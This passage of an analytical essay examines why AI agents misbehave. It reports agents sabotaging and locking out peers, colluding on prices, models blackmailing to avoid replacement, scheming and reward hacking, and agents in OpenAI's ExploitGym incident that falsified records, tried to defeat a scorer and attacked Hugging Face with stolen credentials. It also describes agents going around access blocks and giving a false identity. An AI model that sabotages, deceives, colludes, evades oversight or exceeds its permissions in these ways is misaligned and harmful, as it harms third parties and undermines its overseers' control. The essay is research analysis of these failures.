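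Despite the figure of 98 per cent, Mythos 5 sometimes used force. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, and the agents later reversed this and agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. An analyst who recorded only how each run ended would miss these lock-outs, which could do damage on a working system even if they lasted only minutes.

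A truce is also not always what the users wanted. In many runs that ended in a truce, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to find the best-performing language. The agent with the Rust task looked for criteria that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. The losers then gave up their users' tasks. The application was stable again, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to drop.

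### When agents attribute motives to one another

The agents in this experiment explained one another's behaviour by motives, and this seems to have affected what they did. Anthropic reports that some agents stopped escalating after they came to see the interference as the result of conflicting instructions rather than hostility. Some wrote apologies in the shared files.

A description without motives therefore has to mention the hostility that agents attributed to others, without claiming that any agent was hostile. For example, an analyst can check the statement "Agent 1 wrote that another party was blocking it on purpose" against the text Agent 1 produced. Once written, that text stays in the agent's context and can influence its next step, as an error message would. This can happen even if no agent was hostile, since all three could have been wrong about the others.

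The evidence for this part of the mechanism is suggestive but does not establish a cause. Anthropic suspects that agents settle when they consider what the others are trying to do and can foresee their reactions, and it attributes the spirals of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a failure to do this. But a model that recognises conflicting instructions may also be better at proposing a truce or stopping to ask for help, and any of these could have ended the conflict. The reasons an agent gives in writing may also differ from what produced the act.

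To help explain the sabotage, an experimenter could add one sentence to each agent's context before the run, saying that two other agents have instructions to use other languages. If sabotage became rare, the lack of this information must have been an important cause, probably because it led the agents to assume hostility. If sabotage stayed as common, the incompatible instructions would be enough to explain it.

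Changes at other steps could also prevent the behaviour. One person could choose the language before any agent starts. Tighter permissions on the shared machine would make lock-outs impossible, though the agents would still disagree. Anthropic reports no runs with any of these changes, so their effects are still predictions.

### Does the behaviour come from the model or the situation?

Changing an agent's instructions will not help much if the same model behaves the same way under any instructions. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, therefore recommend finding the source of a behaviour before choosing a remedy. They divide the possible sources into two layers. The foundational layer determines what an agent can do, and includes its architecture, memory, attention and internal representations. The modulation layer shapes how the agent uses those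 abilities, and includes its role, objectives, interactions with other agents and the rules it works under.

The analyst varies the prompt, role, objective and rules to find which layer a pattern comes from. The pattern probably comes from the modulation layer if it shifts with these changes, and from the foundational layer if it persists.

In the migration experiment, Anthropic kept the situation the same and changed the model, which strongly affected how the runs ended. But every model began to sabotage, so either the situation is enough to start the conflict or all the Claude models tested share a tendency to respond this way. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving all three instances the same target language, or by running models from other companies.

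Another Anthropic experiment varied both the model and the prompt. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The games were bad with all three prompts, and Anthropic found that the choice of prompt made little difference.

The models, however, worked together in very different ways. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 requests to merge code into the shared version and Opus 4.6 agents made 980, but few went through, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. By the rule of Zhang and colleagues, these habits probably come from the foundational layer. The experiment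 gives no reason to think that the agents that kept to their own files would have defended them, so it doesn't support calling those agents territorial.

Zhang and colleagues propose the framework but do not test it in an experiment. The line between the layers is also unclear in places. They put training on human feedback in the modulation layer, although this training changes a model's weights and its effects may persist whatever the prompt. By their rule, that persistence would point to the foundational layer. They also count the context window as memory, which puts it in the foundational layer, but the people who run an agent control much of what its context contains. An analyst can avoid these problems by reporting which changes altered the behaviour and which did not, without assigning the behaviour to a layer.

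### Failures without hostility

Sabotage makes people look for a motive. Anthropic's report also describes several failures that could look deliberate but need no hostility at all.

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, with the same name. The simultaneous start triggered this clash, which could happen without any agent seeing another's choice. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.6 in that context, 30 independent instances will choose it 18 times on average. Staggering the start or assigning names in advance would probably have prevented the clash.

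Letting agents communicate does not always make their behaviour more varied. When Anthropic asked a group of communicating agents to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems. Anthropic also had communicating agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. The agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their scores and looks like betrayal from one player's side.

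Such uniformity changes the risk to the whole system even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. All ten will make it together about once in ten trillion occasions if their mistakes are independent, but once in 20 if they always act alike. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expected failures of this kind because a small number of similar models will probably power many agents. Anthropic thinks agents in real use will vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models.

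In the most extreme case, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Presumably this began when a job did not get through. Asking more often improves one agent's chances if the others do nothing, but when all of them do it, the requests use up the capacity. It would be odd to call this greed, because an agent that wanted only one job accepted would have the same reason to keep asking. A limit on requests per agent might have prevented the flood. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the model and the prompt.

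Similar failures occurred with older models. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language models shared a stock of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half the runs.

Groups can also fail because each agent sees only part of the evidence. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts known to all four supported the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents supported the right one. Across 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents could evidently reason from the facts, so the groups that chose wrongly failed to share them or to give them enough weight. This doesn't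 imply that any agent was hiding information. Anthropic notes that human groups also tend to converge on what everybody already knows.

### Matching prices without an agreement

Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each had the same wholesale cost and the task of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices.

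When sellers can see each other's prices, those prices can stay high even if nobody has promised anything. Suppose that four sellers with a cost of 10 charge 14 and share 100 buyers equally. Each earns 100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the buyers and earns 399 in that round. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more. After four rounds it still has 399, but it would have had 400 if it had kept its price at 14. A seller that expects this response therefore has a reason to keep its price up.

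But the agents may have matched prices because they copied the board, or because instances of one model worked out the same price from the same costs, much as 18 agents chose the same branch name. An experimenter could test this by hiding the board. If the prices still matched, the agents could not have been copying one another. The experimenter could also give the agents different costs and see whether their prices still matched.

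High prices can arise from much simpler systems. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Its adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Buyers pay more whether or not anyone intended collusion. Hammond and colleagues note that basic pricing programs may learn to collude without their developers wanting it, and that it may be hard to say that such a program *intends* to collude.

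### An agent that took itself for a twin

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which 20 researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun, and exchanged messages on Discord, a chat platform. Early on, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. The owner had misidentified the trigger, which was a user who had been stepping in every few messages and making the agents write more.

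The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose. In one attempt, someone asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another called Flux. Flux's own earlier messages appeared in the channel under its user ID, and Flux treated them as coming from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly identified the problem but did not intervene, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes. Flux disclosed its code because its output came back to it as input and it misread the user ID, so the explanation needs no motive such as vanity or a wish for company. Marking an agent's own messages clearly in its context would probably have prevented this.

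In another attempt, each agent had instructions to answer the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. These instructions supply a trigger, a response and feedback, but no stopping condition. According to the web version of the study, the agents talked for about an hour on 8 February, planned a way for agents to coordinate, and then cancelled the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. The preprint by Shapira and colleagues says they talked for at least nine days and that the owner intervened. The web version is probably a correction, but the difference matters because it affects whether we conclude that the agents can end such a loop themselves or need a human to do it.

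### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Conflict happens when agents have different objectives and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want.

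The duplicated branch names are miscoordination, the flooded job queue is conflict, and the matched prices are collusion. None of these labels implies ill will. The relay between Ash and Flux doesn't fit any of them, because both agents did what they had been told. Hammond and colleagues treat failures from incompetence or vulnerability separately.

In the migration experiment, a run that leaves the application unusable for four hours is clearly conflict, because any agreement would have been better for at least one agent and worse for none. Suppose instead that the Rust agent locks the others out in the first minute, without wasting anyone's resources, and finishes its task. The others could then succeed only if the Rust agent failed. If finishing the task is each agent's only objective, this is not conflict by the definition of Hammond and colleagues, which depends only on what matters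 to the agents. Most engineers would still call it sabotage, because they also care about how an agent gets its way.

Whether behaviour counts as collusion also depends on what people want. Sellers that keep their prices high and agents that take turns in a job queue both hold back for a shared benefit, but only the sellers harm a third party. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that Idowu and colleagues (2026) list the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open problems in preventing collusion.

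### What the method can miss

Once the outcome is known, an analyst can fill in all eight steps for almost any episode. If the 30 agents had chosen 30 different branch names, the analyst could have said that the model had many names to choose from. The same problem arose for beliefs in Dennett's lectern example, and leaving out motives doesn't solve it. The analyst should therefore write down, before running the agents again, one change that should stop the behaviour and one that should make no difference. In the branch case, assigning names should stop the clash, but telling the agents to be friendly should not. When the only evidence is a single past incident that nobody can rerun, a convenient but wrong explanation is much harder to rule out.

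Descriptions meant to leave goals out can also easily imply them. "Interference" implies that somebody was trying to do something, and "defensive" implies an expected threat. *Institutional AI* calls the three categories of Hammond and colleagues "incentive-grounded", which is accurate, because distinguishing miscoordination from conflict requires specifying each agent's goal. Attributing a goal is harmless when it is written in the agent's instructions, but it is a mistake for the analyst to infer one from the outcome and then present it as a neutral fact about the system.

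Leaving goals out altogether can also be a mistake. Suppose the operator of the job queue limits each account to one request a second. An analyst who has recorded only that a rejected job triggers rapid requests will predict that the flood will stop. One who thinks the agents act to get their jobs accepted will also check whether they open more accounts.

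## What do an agent's own words show about why it acted?

Agents usually write something before they act. Suppose agent A in the server example wrote this just before it locked agent B out: "B is trying to sabotage me, so I'm removing its access." An engineer would then seem to have A's own explanation for the lockout. Models produce text like this in their chain of thought (the intermediate text they write before acting or answering), in messages to other agents, and in answers to questions afterwards.

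### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence may be a report of something in the model's computation that amounts to a belief that B is hostile and that leads A to lock B out. In that case, A should still lock B out if the engineer deletes the sentence and lets A carry on. But if A's context had shown from the start that B was following an instruction from the auditors, A should neither write the sentence nor lock B out.

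Or the sentence about sabotage may help cause the lock-out, even if it described nothing when A wrote it. The agents' accusations may have had a similar effect in Anthropic's migration experiment. If the engineer replaces A's sentence with "B has a different task", A should become less likely to act against B.

The sentence may also have little to do with the lock-out. Complaints of sabotage are common in human writing, and the model may produce one because it suits the situation, while the lock-out depends only on the response time. In that case, deleting or replacing the sentence would not affect the lock-out. Telling A to write in a dry, technical style would remove the sentence, but the lock-out would still happen.

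Deleting the sentence can't show whether it was a report or mere style, because A locks B out either way. To tell these apart, the engineer also has to change what the sentence is about, by giving A better information about B. The sentence can also be both a report and an influence, since it stays in the context after A writes it and may push A further toward locking B out.

### Do the written reasons matter?

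In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what determined its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was presumably the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

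Given these rates, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hint swayed one of Claude's answers, and then finds no mention of it in the chain of thought. If Claude never mentions hints that had no effect, the chance falls only to 43 per cent.

However, the hints were easy to use without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is more revealing when a task is so hard that the model has to write out its steps. Reward hacking often requires that kind of planning. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a second model look for reward hacking, it caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the first model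 for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether training has discouraged the kind of text they are looking for.

The experiment most relevant to A's sentence is in *Thought Branches* (2025), by Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues. In the test, a model runs a company's email, learns that the company is about to replace it, and has the means to blackmail someone. The researchers removed sentences about self-preservation from the model's reasoning, had the model write something else at that point, and let it continue many times. The rate of blackmail hardly changed, so these sentences probably had little influence on it. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, because the model tended to write the same plan again later, but keeping them out had a large effect. If A resembles these models, "I'm removing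 its access" affects what happens next more than "B is trying to sabotage me" does.

Macar and colleagues also found that text pasted in by hand has smaller and less stable effects than text the model produced itself. So an engineer who replaces the original sentence with "B has a different task" and sees no change may conclude too quickly that the original had no effect.

### Motives without acts, and acts without motives

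An agent may also write about a motive and then not act on it. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. Each of its 400 scenarios contains a harmless task that the agent can complete honestly. The researchers could add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, a threat of replacement, hints about how to proceed, or a statement about who was watching. A monitoring program looked for signs of scheming in both the agent's reasoning and its actions.

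Pressure often led agents to write about scheming in their reasoning without acting on it. In other runs, agents acted covertly and their reasoning gave no sign of it. Anyone who judges danger by counting sentences that sound like motives will overestimate it in the first kind of run and miss it in the second. The same caution applies to the motives that investigators inferred from what the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote.

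An explicit long-term goal in the agent's instructions influenced scheming the most, and an investigator can read those instructions without interpreting the agent's reasoning. The rate of scheming is less informative, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. The monitor is also a language model, though it agreed well with human judges.

### Shanahan's role-play account

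Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, had already proposed a version of the third reading with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). On their account, a chatbot's model continues the lines of a character, and the "I" in its text refers to that character. Words such as "wants" and "fears" describe the character, as they would someone in a play, without implying that the model wants or fears anything.

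They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. Unlike a person, a model may write "I've thought of something" without having chosen an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

The engineer can run this check by asking A fifty times, always from the same stored context, why it locked B out. If A cites sabotage in twenty replies, the response time in twenty and the auditors in ten, it is probably making up reasons when asked. The engineer would learn less from fifty identical replies, because a model can produce the same plausible story every time.

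Even when an agent is playing a role, its words can affect what it does next. A model that has just written the lines of a character under attack will probably have the character fight back, because that fits the story. Shanahan and colleagues accept that an agent playing a character determined to survive could do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

One reply to their account is that the distinction between a role and a trait matters little if the model rarely leaves the role. An actor stops playing a character when the play ends, but training makes a model act as the same assistant in nearly every context. If treating that assistant as having certain beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does in unscripted situations, then by Dennett's standard it has them. The role-play account is strongest when a small change of prompt produces a different character with different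 apparent wishes, as happened with some of the models that Perrault and Wilder tested.

### Why it is hard to say what a model believes

Suppose A's sentence about sabotage is false. A may be mistaken, playing a part, or trying to mislead whoever reads the log. To tell which, the engineer has to know what A believed, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why this is difficult.

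The paper is about tools meant to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To test such a tool, researchers need examples that they are confident are deceptive, and the paper argues that they lack them. One reason is that a trained response can look just like a plan. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

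Models raise the same problem. In one experiment the paper discusses, a model was trained to summarise loan applications for another instance, which made the decisions. The training rewarded bias in favour of applicants of certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality that a monitor found in the summary. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have worked out how to hide the bias from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people without representing the monitor. The paper's guess is that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but it says that only further investigation could tell.

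Role play makes the labels uncertain too. Because assistants are usually trained to be honest, researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage lying. A model that then lies may intend to mislead someone, or it may have taken the prompt as an instruction to play a liar.

A prompt can also change what a model believes, if "believes" is the right word. A model can therefore contradict what it wrote in another context without lying, because the new context may have changed what it treats as true. If A's context contains a false security notice that calls B an intruder, A's sentence about sabotage could be sincere.

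The paper recommends varying the situation and seeing how the model's actions change, much as with the dog. It also says that chains of thought are a sound basis for labelling deception in current models, though perhaps not in future ones. This is compatible with the results on hints, since a written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception even if the absence of one is weak evidence of honesty.

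### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers can also look for something like a motive in a model's activations, without relying on what it writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write roughly 1,200 short stories for each, about a character feeling that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, averaged its activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text. The result for each word is a direction in the model's activations, which they call an emotion vector.

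The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In prompts where a user reports taking Tylenol and only the dose varies, activity along the "afraid" vector rises and activity along the "calm" vector falls as the dose increases.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations as it ran, which they call steering. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons without steering would win about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

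The blackmail test gives more serious evidence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs across a set of these scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on reward hacking in coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. If we describe the model as "desperate", we can therefore predict that the same internal change will also make it cheat at programming. We couldn't predict this from "acts to avoid replacement". The word "desperate" is thus useful by the standard that ruled out Dennett's lectern, where the attribution let us predict nothing new.

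The coding tests also suggest that an agent's tone may not reveal what influenced its behaviour. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by the same amount, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. In 2026, Anthropic also reported separate work on internal thoughts in Claude that do not appear in its output.

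Steering with "anger" produced something close to spite. Moderate steering increased blackmail. Strong steering led the model to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which harmed him and gave up the model's only leverage. This meets the strict definition of spite if the model expected no other gain. But the model may have been trying to expose wrongdoing, and testing this would require a secret that was embarrassing but involved no wrongdoing.

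The experiments don't settle whether Claude feels anything, as both accounts stress. They measure representations and behaviour, which could be the same in a system with no feelings. The vectors are also active when the model deals with other people's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague, and only later as it weighed its own position. To interpret this vector's activity, an analyst needs to know whose desperation the model is representing.

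Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. The model can keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier parts of its context, but the researchers found no persistent activity that would amount to an emotional state. Their results could support the claim that an agent was "desperate" as it chose to cheat, but not the claim that A resented B all night.

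The labels may also be inaccurate. Stories about desperate people tend to involve urgency and a lack of options, and the "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt", so it may represent time pressure rather than desperation. The researchers tried to remove patterns unrelated to emotion but think some probably remain. Steering with a vector taken from stories about people who are hurried but content would help test this. Steering also strengthens a representation artificially, so the representation may have a larger effect than it does in an ordinary run.

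### The agents that wrote back

In October 2026, an informal group of outside researchers called Swarmchasers questioned a group of agents about their motives while the agents were still running. The researchers had found the agents on cloud servers of the Chinese company Tencent, where they kept trying to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Swarmchasers recorded more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. A typical task, according to TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. When Amap blocked them, agents ran their own code through a public security scanner's browser, and some tried access keys they had found on the open web.

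Swarmchasers published a first report on 4 October and then noticed that agents had started using the word "fleet", which the group had coined for them. It added text to the page, hidden from human readers, inviting agents to send requests for help to an inbox. According to TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!*, this text falsely claimed that the service had already helped other agents. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the group also used the page to ask agents which model they were, what their task was and who operated them.

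After replies began to arrive, the group invited Dylan Freedman, a *New York Times* reporter, to send a question. He asked the agents who they were and what motivated them. According to his account, published in Spanish in Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), an answer arrived in Chinese about an hour later. The agent wrote that it was a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude running in the program Claude Code, that a user had asked it a factual question about a tourist site on Amap, and that it had taken no part in any coordinated action.

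The agent's description of its task was probably accurate. It matched what the researchers had seen in the logs. Other agents' accounts of the services they had tried to use also matched the logs. An agent can copy these details from its context, which contains its task and the results of its requests.

The denial of coordination is less informative than it looks, because an instance knows about other instances only if its context mentions them. If a program had divided the work among a hundred instances without telling them, each could have written the same denial. However, the researchers also found no evidence that the agents communicated in real time.

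The claim to be Claude was probably false. The researchers asked 12 known models to write programs under similar restrictions and compared the results with 426 programs written by the agents. Exame's *Eu sou o Claude* (2026) reports that the Claude models used capital letters in the opening line of a web page 79 to 97 per cent of the time, while none of the agents' programs did. About two thirds of the agents' programs fitted on a single line, compared with 3 to 10 per cent of Claude's. The researchers don't regard this as proof, because instructions can also change how a model writes code.

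An agent that gives a false name is not necessarily lying. The program that ran the agents may have told them that they were Claude Code, or the model may have learned the name from text that Claude wrote. The researchers asked several models who they were without giving them any such instruction. Tencent's Hy3 claimed to be Claude in 29 of 36 trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9 of 44, but neither did so in 12 trials in Chinese. Since the answer to Freedman was in Chinese, this is slight evidence that the agents had been given an instruction, though a model that claimed to be Claude a fifth of the time would still have about a 7 per cent chance of never doing so in 12 trials. Exame reported in its headline that the agents had lied, but noted in the article that the investigation showed no intent to deceive.

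The agents' stated motive does not explain why they worked around the blocks. An agent with this task could have stopped at the first block and told its user that the data was unavailable. A column in Mint sums up the motive as answering users' questions as accurately as possible, and concludes that an ordinary goal is enough to cause trouble. The logs are consistent with that goal, but also with a habit, learned in training, of trying another route after every failed request.

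One way to tell these apart is to see whether an agent stops when it has its answer. One agent thanked the researchers and said it had confirmed that six place labels matched its own results, which fits a concern for accuracy, if the agent really made the comparison. But The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the researchers could not tell whether an agent had read a result or finished its task. The researchers' conversations with the agents could not replace an experiment either, because the agents had come to the inbox after reading a false description of it, and some refused to give details on security grounds.

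To learn more about why the agents acted, Tencent, which confirmed that they came from tests of other companies' models, could repeat the tests with an added instruction to report a block and stop. If an agent stopped, it had probably used workarounds before because its original instructions did not rule them out. If it continued, its account of itself as an assistant answering a user's question would have left out something important about why it acted.

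## What did rival accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident explain?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment without direct internet access. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do.

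All the agents installed software packages from the same internal service. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving each other messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. They ran commands on its production servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week later.

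About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

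### The attack depended on a mistake

Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated flags, so any of them could produce the right one without breaking into Hugging Face or anything else. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. OpenAI had not set up a check on how agents obtained their flags, but the agents had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong route.

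For the next few days the agents worked mostly on getting past an examiner that did not exist. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and find out how the scorer worked. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped that stored records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer made its decisions.

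The agents' belief about the scorer explains why they kept searching after they had the flag, which is hard to explain without attributing a belief to them. A functional account, in which an impossible task triggers a search for some other way to get the flag, is accurate but predicts that the search would end once they had it. If the belief explanation is right and OpenAI had added a line to each agent's context saying that the scorer checked only the flag, the agents would probably have cheated on the test but left Hugging Face alone. If they simply had a taste for breaking into things, we would expect them to attack anyway.

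OpenAI writes in its report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and treats the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Keeping answer keys out of reach would help if agents are looking for answers, but would do little if they are trying to get past a scorer they have misunderstood.

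### What 100 agents wrote about joining

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The analysis agents labelled each transcript with every reason they detected.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
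| A solution to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

The categories overlap heavily. The counts add up to 367, so the average agent received nearly four labels, and at least 86 agents received both of the top two. The 21 agents in the last row were therefore not a separate group that joined to help others instead of learning about the scorer. When the analysis agents picked one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, leaving roughly 10 per cent for everything else, including helping peers.

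The figure of 97 fits what the agents were doing before the attack, but Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear in its write-up that this was deceptive. A model that does this may record an agent's justification as the agent's motive. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no case of it lying. Having people label a sample, and a model from another company label all 100, would show how much the counts depend on who does the labelling.

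The choice of transcripts also limits what can be concluded. These 100 agents joined after others had already found a way in, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack. Almost all the transcripts also came from agents that had used the message board. To learn what made agents join, we would also want transcripts from agents that had impossible tasks and never looked for help, because they may also have written that they wanted to know how the scorer worked. Even if every label were correct, the table would cover only written reasons, and the experiments with hints showed that these can leave out what determined the behaviour.

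None of the labels involves hostility towards Hugging Face, which is some evidence against spite. The history of the attack is better evidence, because the agents targeted the company when it seemed useful. The coordinator that had assigned much of the work on the scorer seemed to lose interest once a search of Hugging Face's systems found no connection to the programs in its test.

### Harmless intentions and known limits

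Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent had not been trying to break things. He thought it had been mapping what it could do and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts support Carreira's claim that the agents had no malice, but not the claim that they were ignorant. Wijk and colleagues had a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts checked for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often wrote that they understood this, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

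A few agents held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that this was social engineering. The agent that had proposed the plan complied. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

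The explanation that the agents were "just completing a task" therefore leaves out that they had information about a limit, in some cases wrote it down, and usually went past it. If they had lacked that information, a clearer instruction might have been enough, but the instructions already told them to use only the specified vulnerability and said that they would fail if they used any other approach. The agents seem to have treated this as a fact about scoring that they could get around, rather than as a limit on what they were allowed to do.

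In a post summarising its findings, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while its technical report calls them a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluations. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different goals. The agents were trying to get a passing score, but OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a particular vulnerability, which a passing score obtained in some other way would not show.

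### OpenAI's explanation from training

OpenAI gives the fullest account of where the agents' tendencies came from. It attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks.

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal runs, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

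OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. It links this to persistence, which is plausible, but an agent that runs for longer also has more time to find the messages by chance. Comparing a persistent model with a less persistent one after the same number of steps could separate the two explanations.

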